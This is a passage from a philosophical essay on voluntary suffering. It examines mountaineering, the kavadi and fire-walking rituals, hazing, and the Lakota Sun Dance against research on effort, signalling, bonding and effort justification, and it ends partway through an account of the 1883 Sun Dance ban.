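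The wish to finish explains why people stay in a miserable situation better than why they enter one. It also explains Voytek Kurtyka's unhappiness about missing the summit of Gasherbrum IV. But people feel the same pull when they are close to finishing a crossword. In *The Sweet Spot*, Paul Bloom describes an intermediate case. For a school project, his son climbed the height of Everest in a climbing gym, just under a thousand feet a day for thirty days, and kept a blog about where he would have been on the real mountain. He found it gruelling, complained bitterly and loved it. The goal was hard and the climbing fairly unpleasant, but an absolute ban on intense suffering probably wouldn't forbid any of it.

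Mastery is one motive for climbing, but it reduces suffering. People enjoy doing what they are good at, and especially enjoy controlling their surroundings. Cole reports research in which a feeling of control made pain easier to tolerate and reduced fear, which might be why climbers worry less about dangers they can influence than about falling rocks. A climber who has mastered the cold therefore suffers less from it than a beginner. She may have had to suffer to gain that mastery, but the suffering was then a means to it, and a better teacher or better gloves might have spared her some of it.

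Loewenstein's last motive is meaning. He found that climbers who had nearly died almost always wanted to give more time to the people they loved and less to money and career. He thinks the shock of nearly dying stops people from putting this off. Recent interviews and fieldwork with climbers also link meaning to mortality. Kopp's *Why Do Consumers Risk Their Lives to Climb Mountains?* (2025) says climbers get their deepest satisfaction from disciplined preparation and managing risk well, more than from thrills or the summit. The University of Mississippi's *Why Some Adventurers Chase Danger to Find Meaning* (2025) adds that awareness of death strengthens climbers' sense of who they are and of belonging with other climbers. The researchers asked people who had already built their lives around climbing, so we should expect flattering answers. Still, when these climbers explain what makes climbing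 meaningful, they talk about danger and competence, and danger can remind them of death without causing pain, as when an avalanche narrowly misses them.

### What mountaineers gain that skydivers don't

In *Great expectations*, Barlow, Woodman and Hardy (2013) argue from four studies that mountaineers mainly want emotion regulation (control over what they feel) and agency (the sense that their own actions decide what happens to them). Psychologists used to explain all dangerous sports by sensation seeking, the idea that some people need unusually strong stimulation. Barlow and colleagues argue that skydivers do want sensation, but this explanation never fitted mountaineering well because so much of the sport consists of melting snow and waiting.

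Researchers studying mountaineers' motives had to write a new questionnaire, because the standard one measures thrill seeking partly by whether people say they would like to climb mountains. The new one covers the periods before, during and after the sport, and people answer on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement in Barlow's thesis is about having to handle strong emotions during the sport, and another is about finding them easier to handle afterwards.

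The thesis compares three groups:

- 28 mountaineers, who spent at least 15 days a year on expeditions and had 18 years of experience on average;
- 35 skydivers, who had made at least 24 jumps in the past year;
- 28 people who played low-risk sports such as football or golf.

The skydivers wanted more sensation beforehand than the other groups, felt more of it during the sport and were more satisfied afterwards. The mountaineers did not differ significantly from the footballers and golfers on any of these three measures. During their sports, mountaineers and skydivers both reported more emotional control and agency than the footballers and golfers. Afterwards, only the mountaineers still felt a benefit, scoring higher than both other groups on a combined measure of agency and emotional control when Barlow adjusted for sensation (p < 0.05 for each comparison).

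This comparison did not show that mountaineers start out with less control over their everyday lives than other people. Barlow had expected that they would, and that they climbed to make up for it. In a later study, mountaineers differed most from the other groups in how much control they *expected* to have, so they seem to hold themselves to a higher standard.

These results fit Kurtyka's idea of climbing as keeping one's dignity, but they don't show that climbing caused the benefit. The mountaineers were 38 years old on average, the skydivers 29 and the low-risk group 26, and people often get better at handling their emotions as they age. People who already handle their emotions well may also be more likely to keep going on expeditions for 18 years.

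Barlow thinks many mountaineers live with a vague anxiety that they can't trace to anything specific. On a mountain they have something definite to fear and something to do about it, and they come home feeling more able to cope with other people, especially in close relationships. If he is right, the benefit depends on an unpleasant emotion, because the climber needs some fear to control. Skydivers are presumably frightened too, but Barlow points out that they have to control themselves for minutes, whereas mountaineers have to do so for days or weeks. Expeditions are also more dangerous than jumps, in different ways, and much more miserable, and the questionnaire didn't measure misery. Comparing comfortable and wretched expeditions of the same length would tell us more about the role of misery.

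### The effort paradox

People usually choose the easier of two ways to get the same thing. But they often value something more because it was hard to get, and sometimes choose hard work when they could avoid it. Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola describe this pattern in *The Effort Paradox* (2018) and argue that effort counts against an activity but can also add value, both to the activity itself and to what it produces.

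In 2012, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely described the IKEA effect, in which people value things more when they have built them themselves. They had some people assemble a plain storage box and gave others the same box already built. The builders offered 78 cents for theirs on average, and the others offered 48. In another experiment, builders who had to stop before the last steps offered much less than those who finished, so effort seems to add value mainly when it succeeds. The American Alpine Club's *Moods of the Mountains and Climbers* similarly claims that success against a stormy mountain increases a climber's satisfaction in proportion.

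Later experiments measured meaning directly. In six studies, Aidan Campbell, Yiyi Wang and Inzlicht (2025) varied how hard people worked, or imagined working, and asked how meaningful the task was. People generally found a task more meaningful when it took more effort, even if it was pointless. Georgia Clay and colleagues (2022) showed that people can also learn to like effort. They rewarded some participants for how hard they tried, and those participants later chose harder arithmetic problems even though they would get no reward for it.

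These experiments offer little support for suffering, because nobody in them suffered much. Building a box is mildly annoying, and hard arithmetic isn't agony. The American Scholar's *Touché-ing the Void*, a review of Bloom's book, mentions a survey of more than two million people in which clergy, soldiers, social workers and library staff found the most meaning in their lives. Bloom comments that these jobs involve personal engagement and some difficulty, which may well mean intense suffering for a soldier but probably doesn't for a librarian.

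The experiments also measure how valuable things seem to people. If the results come from effort justification, where people talk themselves into valuing whatever took a lot of effort, the extra value might be an illusion. We need some philosophy to find out whether hard things really are better.

### Games and achievements

Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he breaks this down into four parts:

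1. a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as standing on a summit;
2. permitted means of reaching it;
3. rules that forbid more efficient means, such as a helicopter;
4. players who accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible.

Some of the obstacles in mountaineering are plainly unnecessary. Kurtyka and Robert Schauer climbed Gasherbrum IV in alpine style, carrying everything with them and doing without stocked camps or ropes fixed in advance. A bigger expedition with full camps might have kept them fed. They could see that the alpine-style rule might leave them hungry, but they didn't choose it for that reason.

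Suits explains why climbers refuse the helicopter, but not why the game is worth playing. In *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka argues that difficult activities are good in themselves, even if the goal is trivial. He compares them to knowledge. Knowing a scientific law that explains many facts is better than knowing how many grains of sand are on a beach, because the law connects many things in an organised way. In a difficult activity, a person likewise has to fit many steps into a plan, where each step depends on others. A climber with frozen hands, for example, has to get a rope, a partner and a stove up a wall in the right order.

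This account doesn't require her to suffer. If anything, it undervalues suffering. Kurtyka and Schauer spent their two nights in the storm mostly sitting still, which isn't very complex, yet many people would call those nights one of the most impressive parts of the climb.

Gwen Bradford's account handles this better. In *Achievement* (2015), she defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently leads to a result. She counts a process as difficult if it takes enough intense effort from the person doing it, so the same slope can be difficult for a novice and easy for a guide. She thinks achievements are good largely because they exercise the will, one of the capacities that make us the kind of beings we are. Nietzsche's praise of overcoming resistance is a similar view. Staying on that ledge could count as difficult if it took an enormous effort of will, even though the two men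 hardly moved.

Someone might object that a great violinist can play a very hard piece with almost no effort, and that her performance is surely an achievement. One could answer that the achievement includes her years of practice, but the example still shows that we admire people for not needing to strain as well as for straining.

### Two climbers on the same route

Suppose Ruth and Ingrid climb the same wall on the same day. They are equally skilled, face the same dangers and reach the summit together. Ruth has had a blinding headache and agonising pain in her feet for three days, and has constantly wanted the pain to stop. Ingrid feels tired but fine. Has Ruth achieved more than Ingrid?

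Many people will feel that Ruth achieved more than Ingrid. One reason is that pain makes everything harder. Ruth had to force herself to tie knots that Ingrid tied without thinking, so on Bradford's view the climb was more difficult for her. We can test whether this extra effort explains the feeling by imagining that Ingrid carried a rucksack so heavy that she had to try exactly as hard as Ruth did. If Ruth still seems to have achieved more, effort can't be the reason. If she no longer does, her agony mattered only because of the effort it demanded, and a heavy rucksack could have demanded the same effort.

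Climbers' customs suggest that they care more about difficulty than about misery. Many think less of an ascent of Everest with bottled oxygen, because the oxygen in effect makes the mountain lower, but nobody thinks much less of an ascent because the climber took an aspirin or had a good sleeping bag. If misery were the point, we would expect climbers to boast about going without aspirin, and few do. Difficulty and misery are hard to separate in practice, though, since a climber who has slept well also climbs better.

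Ruth's defenders have a good answer to this. They can say that she achieved two things and Ingrid achieved one, since both women climbed the wall but Ruth also endured three days of agony without giving up. Removing the agony would remove that second achievement. A heavy rucksack wouldn't replace it, because a rucksack tests whether Ingrid can carry on, while agony weakens Ruth's wish to. If Bradford is right that achievements are good because they exercise the will, it's hard to think of anything that exercises it more directly than refusing to stop when you can and desperately want to.

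I think this answer shows that Ruth has achieved something Ingrid hasn't. It is less clear how much that is worth, or whether it gives anyone a reason to seek out agony. Suppose Ruth's pain had come from a bad tooth that a dentist could have fixed the week before. We would admire her toughness but still tell her to see the dentist. G. E. Moore would say the same about the pain in her feet, since he thought it good to bear an existing evil well but not to create one in order to bear it.

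Unlike the tooth, the thirst on Gasherbrum IV was connected to the mountain. It came from the height, the storm and the decision to travel light. Kurtyka could have prevented it only by climbing in a different style, which in Suits's terms would have been a different game. An abolitionist could reply that we might keep the game and change the player so that he doesn't feel wretched. The fuel would still run out, and Kurtyka would still weaken and have to judge how long he could last. This would keep the danger, the planning and most of the difficulty, but he would no longer endure the thirst or learn whatever he learned about himself by enduring it.

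How much that matters depends partly on whether milder hardship would serve the same purpose. The absolute ban would still allow boredom, tiredness and ordinary cold, which all tempt people to give up. Someone who resists that temptation for a month has exercised her will, but she hasn't found out whether she could do what Ruth did, just as someone who has run ten kilometres doesn't know whether she could run a hundred.

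### Danger without suffering

Climbers often defend misery and danger together, but the following arguments concern only danger. Some philosophers, including Kevin Krein, think that mountaineering can be justified *despite* its risks, which are accepted only for the sake of other goods, such as contact with nature, challenge and exhilaration. Ebert and Robertson argue that it can be justified partly *because* of its risks. They say that exhilaration on a big wall differs from exhilaration in a fast car, partly because of the particular risks that the climber has taken and overcome.

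Louis Lachenal could no longer climb seriously after he suffered frostbite on the first ascent of Annapurna. He took to driving dangerously instead, but his friend Lionel Terray said it was no substitute. This suggests that climbers want more than danger and the fear that comes with it.

In Ebert and Robertson's central case, risk has value when a climber has good reason to think she can handle it and then handles it with skill. They don't praise recklessness, and they acknowledge how dangerous climbing can be. On Denali in Alaska, about 6.3 people die per million hours of climbing, compared with roughly 0.46 per million hours of cycling in Britain, which makes an hour on Denali about fourteen times as deadly. The alpinist Steve House has counted 19 people he once shared a rope with who have since died.

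Their argument has a gap at the end. They find it hard to see how something that gives mountaineering its value could also make it unjustified, but too much of it can do that, just as too much salt can spoil a soup that needs some. Even if risk is part of what makes climbing good, a climber has to ask whether this much of it is worth the chance of leaving her children without a mother. Loewenstein gave up climbing when he had children because he could no longer tolerate the risk.

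The argument about risk starts from the plausible claim that without any risk, the activity wouldn't be mountaineering. Suffering isn't essential to mountaineering in general, since two friends who climb an exposed ridge in sunshine, frightened now and then but happy all day, are mountaineering without suffering. It may still be essential to some kinds of mountaineering, and Ebert and Robertson include "prolonged physical adversity" among the experiences that climbers can't get elsewhere.

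When climbers describe their best moments, though, the suffering has often gone. Ebert and Robertson quote the extreme skier Stefano de Benedetti, who said that when he skied where a fall would kill him, he was so concentrated "there was no space for other thoughts". He called it probably the highest moment of his life. A law against intense suffering would provide no grounds for stopping him, at least unless he fell.

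Climbers can't have the danger of a high mountain without the discomfort, because a storm that might kill them will also make them cold. This makes it hard for them to say which of the two they came for. An engineer who built a mountain for digital climbers could separate the two. Backup copies of the climbers would raise a different problem, by removing much of the danger.

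## What painful rituals do for those who choose them

People who pierce themselves in a ritual add the pain deliberately, unlike climbers, who can say they put up with the cold only because it comes with the mountain. A Tamil Hindu in Mauritius could walk comfortably to the temple of the god Murugan on any day of the year, but on one day each year some men make the walk with hundreds of needles and hooks in their skin.

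### The kavadi procession

A kavadi is a portable altar decorated with flowers and feathers, and people also use the word for the procession in which they carry it. Millions of Tamil Hindus around the world take part every year. In Mauritius the day is a national holiday, and most Tamils there consider it the most important event in their spiritual lives, according to *Effects of extreme ritual practices on psychophysiological well-being* (Xygalatas, Khan and colleagues, 2019).

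Devotees prepare for ten days with prayer and vegetarian fasting. On the day, men pierce their bodies with needles and hooks, and some push a rod through both cheeks. They walk for several hours under the sun, barefoot on hot asphalt or in shoes made of nails, carrying altars called kavadi that can be three metres tall and weigh 60 kilograms. Some also drag chariots the size of minivans by hooks in their backs. The anthropologist Dimitris Xygalatas writes in SAPIENS's *How Rituals of Pain Help Heal* that they finish by climbing 242 steps with the altar still on their shoulders. Women instead carry a pot of milk or a small kavadi, with a single needle or a scarf over the mouth.

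People usually take part because of a vow. A man asks Murugan for a favour, most often healing for himself or a relative, and promises to carry the kavadi in return. Others carry it to thank Murugan for past help. Nobody expects every Tamil to do this every year. Friends and relatives help build the altar, the household gives a large dinner afterwards, and photographs of the man with his piercings go up on the wall. Neighbours consider regular participants more devout and trustworthy, and politicians make sure to attend.

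### Health and mood after an ordeal

To find out whether the kavadi benefits its participants, Xygalatas and his colleagues recruited 19 men who planned to carry one and 20 men from the same town and temple who didn't. Two of the first group dropped out. The rest wore armbands that recorded signs of stress and sleep quality about three weeks before the ritual, during the festival week, and about three weeks after the ritual. They also answered questionnaires before and after.

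The armbands showed that the day was extremely stressful. Three weeks later, the researchers found no change in heart rate, sleep or bodily signs of stress that they could attribute to the ritual, so it apparently did no lasting harm. Depression and anxiety didn't change either, but few of the men had much of either beforehand. The men who had carried a kavadi rated their own health about half a point higher than before on a five-point scale, a significantly larger rise than in the comparison group (p = 0.04). Their quality of life rose slightly while the other men's fell, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

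In SAPIENS, Xygalatas writes that "those who suffered the most got the greatest benefits", and he compares the half of the men with the most piercings to the other half. The scientific paper supports a much weaker claim. Most of the men had only one or two piercings, and just four were in the group with roughly a hundred or more. Those four rated their health higher afterwards, by about 0.7 points after the researchers adjusted for their earlier ratings, but their quality of life wasn't clearly better. With only four men, one man's unusually good month could account for much of the difference.

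Fischer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern at a fire-walk in another Mauritian village. For *The Fire-Walker's High*, they asked 70 people to mark how happy and how tired they felt on a 20-centimetre line, before and after a festival for the goddess Kali. The 28 fire-walkers had walked barefoot for hours without food or water, some with pierced tongues or cheeks, before they crossed the coals. Another 22 were relatives who had walked beside them, and 20 were unrelated spectators.

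All three groups were about equally happy beforehand. Afterwards the fire-walkers averaged 18.5 on the line, their relatives 16.8 and the spectators 14.7. However, no group's happiness changed significantly between the two measurements, so the result doesn't show that walking on fire made anyone happier. The relatives' tiredness rose from 4.3 to 8.3, while the fire-walkers' didn't rise significantly. Fischer and his colleagues suspect that watching someone you love go through an ordeal can be more exhausting than undergoing it, in which case ordeals also strain people who didn't choose them.

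In *Altered States of Consciousness during an Extreme Ritual*, Lee, Klement and colleagues (2016) interpreted the fire-walking study as showing a rise in happiness and expected to find the same. They studied the Dance of Souls, which closes an annual sadomasochism conference in Phoenix, Arizona, and draws partly on the kavadi and on the Sun Dance of the Plains nations. Piercers put hooks or weights through the dancers' skin, and the dancers pull against them for two or three hours while others drum. Of the 83 people who enrolled in the study, 47 danced with piercings. Most of the rest drummed, pierced, led the event or watched.

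The dancers' positive feelings averaged 3.54 out of 5 both before and after the dance. Their negative feelings fell from 1.69 to 1.20. Their stress also fell, even though cortisol, a stress hormone, rose during the dance. Part of these drops may just be nerves wearing off, since people waiting for the hooks are likely to feel tense.

The people without hooks gained nearly as much. Their negative feelings fell from 1.45 to 1.19, their stress also fell, and they felt closer to the other participants by about as much as the dancers did. Lee and colleagues conclude that people didn't need to be pierced to get these benefits, but add that the drummers might not have felt the same if nobody in the room had been wearing hooks.

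*Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* (Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether more pain brings more benefit. The researchers showed 369 Tamils and Christians a photograph of someone either taking part in the kavadi or hiking with a heavy backpack, and asked them to imagine doing the same. The Tamils listed more benefits of the kavadi than the Christians did, above all feeling close to God and becoming pure. But when asked whether a more intense version would make the benefits more likely, both groups most often answered "not at all".

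The researchers had expected the Tamils to say yes. They suggest that the photographs may already have shown as much intensity as most people find suitable. They also note that they interviewed mostly middle-class and upper-class people, who tend to frown on extreme piercing, so poorer Tamils might have answered differently. In the 2019 study, poorer men were more likely to have many piercings, and men with chronic illnesses may have been too, but both findings again depend on those four men.

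None of these researchers could randomly assign people to the ordeal, and devotees would probably not have agreed to it. The people who chose it may therefore have already differed from the others, for example by being more devout or better liked. Fischer and colleagues checked that their groups had similar past experience of fire-walking, which rules out only one such difference. People also tend to make vows when things are going badly, and bad spells often end by themselves, so some participants might have felt better without the ritual. The kavadi carriers and the comparison group rated their health about equally beforehand, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Finally, a man who has just kept his side of a bargain with a god has a reason to say that he feels better, because otherwise he would have to admit that the god had not kept the other side.

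Most of all, these studies lack a group that does everything except the painful part. The men in the comparison group had no hooks, made no vow and did not join the procession up to the temple. Women carrying pots of milk come closer to such a group, but the 2019 study included only men.

### Do the devotees suffer?

Being pierced with a hundred hooks must hurt, but in Brady's sense a person suffers only if they also want the unpleasant experience to stop, and some devotees may not. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 44 kavadi participants in which all but one reported dissociation, such as feeling detached from themselves or losing track of time. Those who reported more dissociation also reported less pain from the piercing.

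Tamils in the 2025 study gave lower estimates than Christians of how much the kavadi would hurt. From a model fitted to the answers, Kundtová Klocová and colleagues estimated a 77 per cent chance that a Tamil would say it hurt only a little or not at all, and a 41 per cent chance that a Christian would. However, Tamils have a reason to play down the pain, because they regard showing it as a sign of insincerity or unworthiness. The researchers have seen devotees struggle, sometimes without success, to keep a calm face during the piercing.

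Some devotees probably suffer badly, while others enter a trance that prevents most of the suffering. An absolute ban on intense suffering would forbid only what the first group experiences. It would allow a devotee who could rely on his trance to use any number of hooks. But he couldn't know in advance that the trance would come, so a cautious lawmaker might forbid him to try.

### Pain as proof of commitment

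One explanation of painful rituals is that they show who can be trusted. Any group whose members help one another attracts free-riders, who want the help without giving any. Saying "I am committed" takes no effort, so free-riders can say it too. According to costly signalling theory, which biologists and economists developed separately, a signal is believable if sending it is worthwhile only for those who have the quality it signals.

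It isn't obvious how hooks would deter free-riders but not believers, since they presumably hurt both. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues propose that believers expect a greater benefit. A free-rider and a believer would both gain the community's trust, but only the believer also expects Murugan to heal his daughter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trust is worth 10 to anyone, the blessing is worth 5 to a believer, and the ordeal is worth −12 to everyone.

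| | Believer | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| Trust gained | 10 | 10 |
| Expected blessing | 5 | 0 |
| Cost of the ordeal | −12 | −12 |
| Total | 3 | −2 |

The believer goes and the free-rider stays at home, so the neighbours are right to trust the man with the hooks. This works as long as

value of trust < cost of the ordeal < value of trust + value of the blessing,

which here means a cost between 10 and 15. If an anaesthetic cream reduced the cost to 2, the free-rider would come out 8 ahead and would go too. The hooks would then tell the neighbours nothing, and before long nobody would gain any trust by wearing them.

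There is decent evidence that people read rituals in this way. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues review studies in which people who had taken part in an extreme ritual in Mauritius gave more to the temple than people who had only prayed, and in which people in India, Tibet and the United States were more likely to turn to religious people for help. In one Mauritian study, parents preferred kavadi participants as husbands for their unmarried daughters more than the daughters did. If the ritual mainly showed strength, the daughters would probably have preferred participants at least as much as their parents did. But the Tamils in the 2025 study thought it only a little likely that the kavadi would make others trust them more, so few people can be doing it mainly to gain trust.

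According to the theory, people must give something up to show commitment, but they needn't suffer. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues give the example of reciting the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures. Someone who has spent years memorising them can recite them almost effortlessly, but an outsider can't fake it. Tamils with high status in Mauritius often avoid the most painful forms of the kavadi, and some people pay for a mass feast instead, which shows their wealth as well as their commitment.

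A rich free-rider would hardly notice the expense of a feast that might ruin a poor believer, but a hook through the cheek presumably hurts both about equally. Pain is therefore one of the few ways a poor person can show commitment as convincingly as a rich one. If a law banned the hooks but allowed the feasts, the poor would lose more than the rich.

The same theory provides an argument for a ban. What counts as impressive depends on what everyone else does. If most men have ten hooks, a man who wants to stand out needs twenty, and soon everybody is in more pain without being any more trusted. People in such a race might welcome a limit. In Mauritius custom already seems to provide one, since neighbours may consider a very extreme performance insincere. Even where custom fails, a limit on the number of hooks would stop the race without banning hooks altogether.

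### Bonding through shared pain

The bonding account holds that people feel closer to each other after suffering together. In *Pain as Social Glue*, Bastian, Jetten and Ferris (2014) had some small groups hold their hands in ice water and do leg squats, or eat a very hot chilli, while others did painless versions. The groups that shared pain felt closer to one another. They also cooperated more in a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Shared Pain Brings People Together*. Each member picked a number from 1 to 7. Everyone did best if all of them picked 7, but if the numbers differed, whoever picked a lower one earned more, so choosing 7 meant trusting the others to do the same.

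Later attempts to repeat the result disagree. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Pain and sharing*, found that pain made people in China more cooperative, but only when they went through it together. Prochazka and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Pain as Social Glue*, repeated the experiment with the game, which had originally involved only 62 people. They tested 153 Czech students and then 158 Slovak students, and found no relevant effect in either group. Their samples were larger, and they had published their plan for the Slovak study in advance, so the effect is probably smaller than it first looked or depends on circumstances that nobody has identified.

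A minute of ice water may be too mild to create strong bonds. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse thinks these come from experiences so intense that people think about them for years. Each person comes to see the experience as part of who they are, and because the others went through it too, the line between self and group blurs. Psychologists call the result identity fusion, and strongly fused people say they would fight or even die for the group. Whitehouse and his colleagues found it among Libyan rebels in 2011. Men who had fought at the front were more likely than those in support roles to feel closer to their battalion than to anyone else, even their families. War differs from ritual in too many ways for us to conclude much about hooks from this. Soldiers at the front protect each other's lives, for example, which might bond them even without pain.

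Evidence from real initiations gives the theory little support. In *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?*, Cimino and Thomas (2022) followed six sets of recruits through an American fraternity's months-long induction, which included hazing, the unpleasant things members make newcomers do. The recruits grew closer to the group over time, but this was only weakly related to the severity of the hazing. Cimino told The Daily Texan (*Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities*, 2022) that the study found slight positive relationships, but that they were "dwarfed" by how much fun the recruits were having.

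### Valuing what one has suffered for

Effort justification offers a less flattering account, and it may also make hard climbs seem more valuable than they are. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested it in 1959 with women who had volunteered to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words aloud to a male experimenter, which was deeply embarrassing at the time. Others read milder words or nothing. They all then heard a discussion that the experimenters had made as boring as they could. According to 1Cademy's *Aronson and Mills' Experiment on Justification of Effort*, the women who had gone through the severe initiation rated the group significantly more favourably than the others did.

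The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that clash. "I humiliated myself to join this" conflicts with "this is dull", and since people can't undo the humiliation, they revise the second thought. In *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson used electric shocks to rule out other explanations, such as relief that the unpleasantness was over. Severe shocks made people like the group more only if they had to take the shocks to join. Kamau's later replication with 70 people, *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?*, found that the effect of a severe initiation depended on whether people also got a reward for completing it. Dissonance theory predicts some dependence of this kind, because a reward gives people another reason for having gone through the initiation.

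Dissonance theory has met with contrary evidence in recent years. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) had many laboratories repeat a different classic experiment, in which people write essays against their own opinions. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than the others, but they did not. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When replication fails*, agree that this result doesn't refute the theory, and the experiment didn't test initiations. But the result is a reason to hope that someone will repeat Aronson and Mills's initiation experiment on the same scale.

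If effort justification is real, it gives abolitionists a good argument against every devotee and climber who says the suffering was worth it. The women all heard the same boring discussion. Those who had suffered to get in liked it more because they had suffered, and would have done so however worthless it was. So their praise isn't evidence that the discussion was good. A man who has carried a kavadi with a hundred hooks in his skin might call that the most meaningful day of his year, but he might well say the same if the day had no value.

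This explanation removes a piece of evidence, but it doesn't show that the day was worthless. To show that, an abolitionist would need an independent measure of the day's worth, as Aronson and Mills had for their discussion. The explanation also can't account for why anyone takes part for the first time. Most Tamils have watched the procession since childhood, but a man making his first vow has not yet endured the hooks and so has no suffering of his own to justify.

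The better reply is that some things become valuable to us partly through what we have put into them. A community becomes a person's own through what she has done for it and with it, whereas a boring discussion is boring however she got into the room. Parents love their children partly because of years of broken sleep, and few people would call that love a mistake on learning this. If the kavadi makes a man care more about his temple and neighbours, and he then helps them and they help him, his attachment is real even if it began with a need to justify the hooks.

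The reply has limits, because by the same process a severe initiation into an exploitative cult would strongly attach members to it and make their lives worse. It may help to ask whether a person would still endorse the attachment if she understood how it formed. The women in the experiment would presumably have admitted that the discussion was dull. A devotee who reads about dissonance might be unconcerned, because he performed the ritual to keep a vow and did keep it.

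### Whether a painless ritual would do

Bonding is the weakest argument for keeping intense pain. Fun did more for solidarity in the fraternity, and in Phoenix the people without hooks gained as much closeness as the dancers did. Shared pain did help in some of the experiments, but it came from ice water and chilli, which an absolute ban would allow. If Whitehouse is right that the deepest bonds require something terrible, milder rituals might not produce them, but nobody has shown this for chosen rituals.

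Effort justification doesn't require agony either. In Aronson and Mills's experiment, embarrassment was enough to make people like a group more. Liking a group more is also a poor reason to want an ordeal, since it would be more sensible to look for a better group.

The signalling account makes the strongest case that the ritual needs pain. If kavadi proves commitment because it hurts, a painless version would be worthless as a signal, and the neighbours would be right not to believe it. But people can also prove commitment through years of study, regular work for the temple, or gifts in proportion to what they earn. These take longer than a procession and are harder for a whole town to see in one afternoon. A community that lost the hooks would lose something useful, but would probably find a replacement within a generation or so.

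All three accounts treat the pain as a means to something else, but the devotees mostly see it as part of an offering. On this view, an offering requires the giver to give up something that matters to them, so giving up comfort is part of the good rather than a way of producing it, which would give the pain constitutive value. Still, an offering can consist of things other than comfort, and the tradition already accepts a pot of milk from women. Tamils in the 2025 study most often said that greater intensity would not make the benefits more likely. A man who has promised Murugan a hundred hooks can't keep that promise with one, but he could have promised something else.

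### Children and others who didn't volunteer

The participants so far have been adults who decided to take part. In Mauritius, some children as young as seven or eight also carry a small kavadi or have a piercing, according to Kundtová Klocová and colleagues. A single needle may hurt no more than an injection, and a girl who has watched her father every year may beg to join in. But chosen suffering requires a person to foresee and accept the suffering, which a seven-year-old can do only to a limited degree. The researchers sometimes noticed the most obvious signs of suffering in younger participants, who presumably hadn't yet learned to hide them.

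Initiations in other places are far harsher. Xygalatas notes in SAPIENS that many societies use painful rituals to mark the passage to adulthood, and that someone who doesn't take part may be humiliated, excluded or worse. A boy who lets himself be cut because he will otherwise never count as a man has accepted the pain in some sense, but only because the adults around him made refusing unbearable.

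Grown men often say they are glad they went through the rite, and the debunking argument is strongest against this kind of testimony. A man whose standing among his people rests on his scars, and who can't go back and decline the rite, has a strong incentive to think well of it whether or not it did him any good. His gratitude is therefore poor evidence that the elders were entitled to hurt him, much as a patient's later happiness doesn't show that doctors were right to treat him against his will.

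Parents face a difficulty, because a boy whose family keeps him out of the rite may lose his place in the community. But he loses it only because the other boys went through the rite. If the whole community switched to a painless rite at once, no boy would lose his place. A law against painful initiations could help families make that change together and protect children without stopping a forty-year-old from keeping his vow.

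Fraternity recruits fall in between. They are adults and they want to join, but they often can't know what they are agreeing to because such groups are secretive. Cimino (2011) sorts explanations of hazing into three families: it builds solidarity, selects committed members, or expresses dominance. After surveying 269 students, Keating, Pomerantz and colleagues proposed in *Going to College and Unpacking Hazing*, among other things, that initiations reinforce the group's hierarchy and make newcomers dependent on it, which fits the dominance explanation. To that extent the pain serves the people who inflict it. Any dancer in Phoenix could ask a piercer to take the hooks out at any moment, but few boys can stop an initiation once it has begun.

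## The Sun Dance when piercing was forbidden

The Sun Dance is the most important ceremony of many Native peoples of the North American Plains. It usually takes place in late spring or early summer and lasts several days. The dancers go without food and water, blow eagle-bone whistles and pray for their relatives and their nation. Among the Lakota, also called the Teton Sioux, some dancers let a holy man push wooden sticks through the skin of their chest or back. A rope connects the sticks to a tree in the centre of the circle, and the dancer pulls until his skin tears.

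The United States government outlawed the Sun Dance in 1883, and in 1895 Canada made it a crime to take part in any ceremony that included wounding. The Lakota danced in public for years without piercing before it returned, so they could compare the original dance with one without its worst pain.

### What the dancers offer

In *Sun Dance*, Schiffman (2024) writes that people who danced for personal reasons usually did so because they or someone they loved had nearly died. They gave their flesh to Wakan-Tanka, the Great Mystery that sustains all life, and prayed for the welfare of everyone. Schiffman adds that dancers originally thought of this offering as "giving back", and that it became a form of repentance only after 1883, under Christian and especially Catholic influence.

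Chased-by-Bears, who belonged to a Sioux people closely related to the Lakota, explained why the gift had to be flesh to the ethnologist Frances Densmore, who recorded his words in *Teton Sioux Music* (1918). He said that a man who offers Wakan-Tanka a horse only gives what Wakan-Tanka already owns, whereas his body is his own. Nobody would believe a man was in earnest if he gave tobacco and kept back the best thing he had. This last remark resembles the signalling theory of the kavadi, but Chased-by-Bears mainly had an offering in mind, as most kavadi carriers do.

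He was talking about flesh, though, not pain. A local anaesthetic would leave the gift intact if the gift is the flesh, but would ruin it if the dancer is offering what he endures.

Some Lakota danced without piercing long before any government forbade it. Schiffman, citing Densmore, reports that a man promised aloud only to take part, and decided privately whether to just dance, hang from poles or drag buffalo skulls. Other nations never pierced. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln lists the Ute, Shoshone and Crow as peoples who make their sacrifice through fasting and intense dancing instead. So for at least some participants, a Sun Dance without piercing was already a real Sun Dance. Even without piercing, several days of dancing in the heat without water can be agonising.

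### What the two governments banned

About 9,000 people, almost a third of all Lakota, came to the Sun Dance of 1882, according to the New-York Historical Society's *The Sun Dance*. That December, Interior Secretary Henry Teller wrote to Hiram Price, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, demanding an end to such dances. Teller gives two main reasons in *Courts of Indian Offenses*. He thought the dances stirred up "the warlike passions of the young warriors" because older men boasted there of killing, theft and rape. He also thought they hindered "civilization", by which he meant Native people owning property as individuals, marrying one spouse for life and sending their children to school.

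Teller's fear of war had some basis. In June 1876 Sitting Bull led a Sun Dance as the army approached, and within weeks the Lakota and their allies beat General Crook and then Custer. But Teller never mentions the dancers' pain. He also wanted to stop the scalp dance, the work of medicine men, and the custom of giving away or destroying a family's property when one of its members died.

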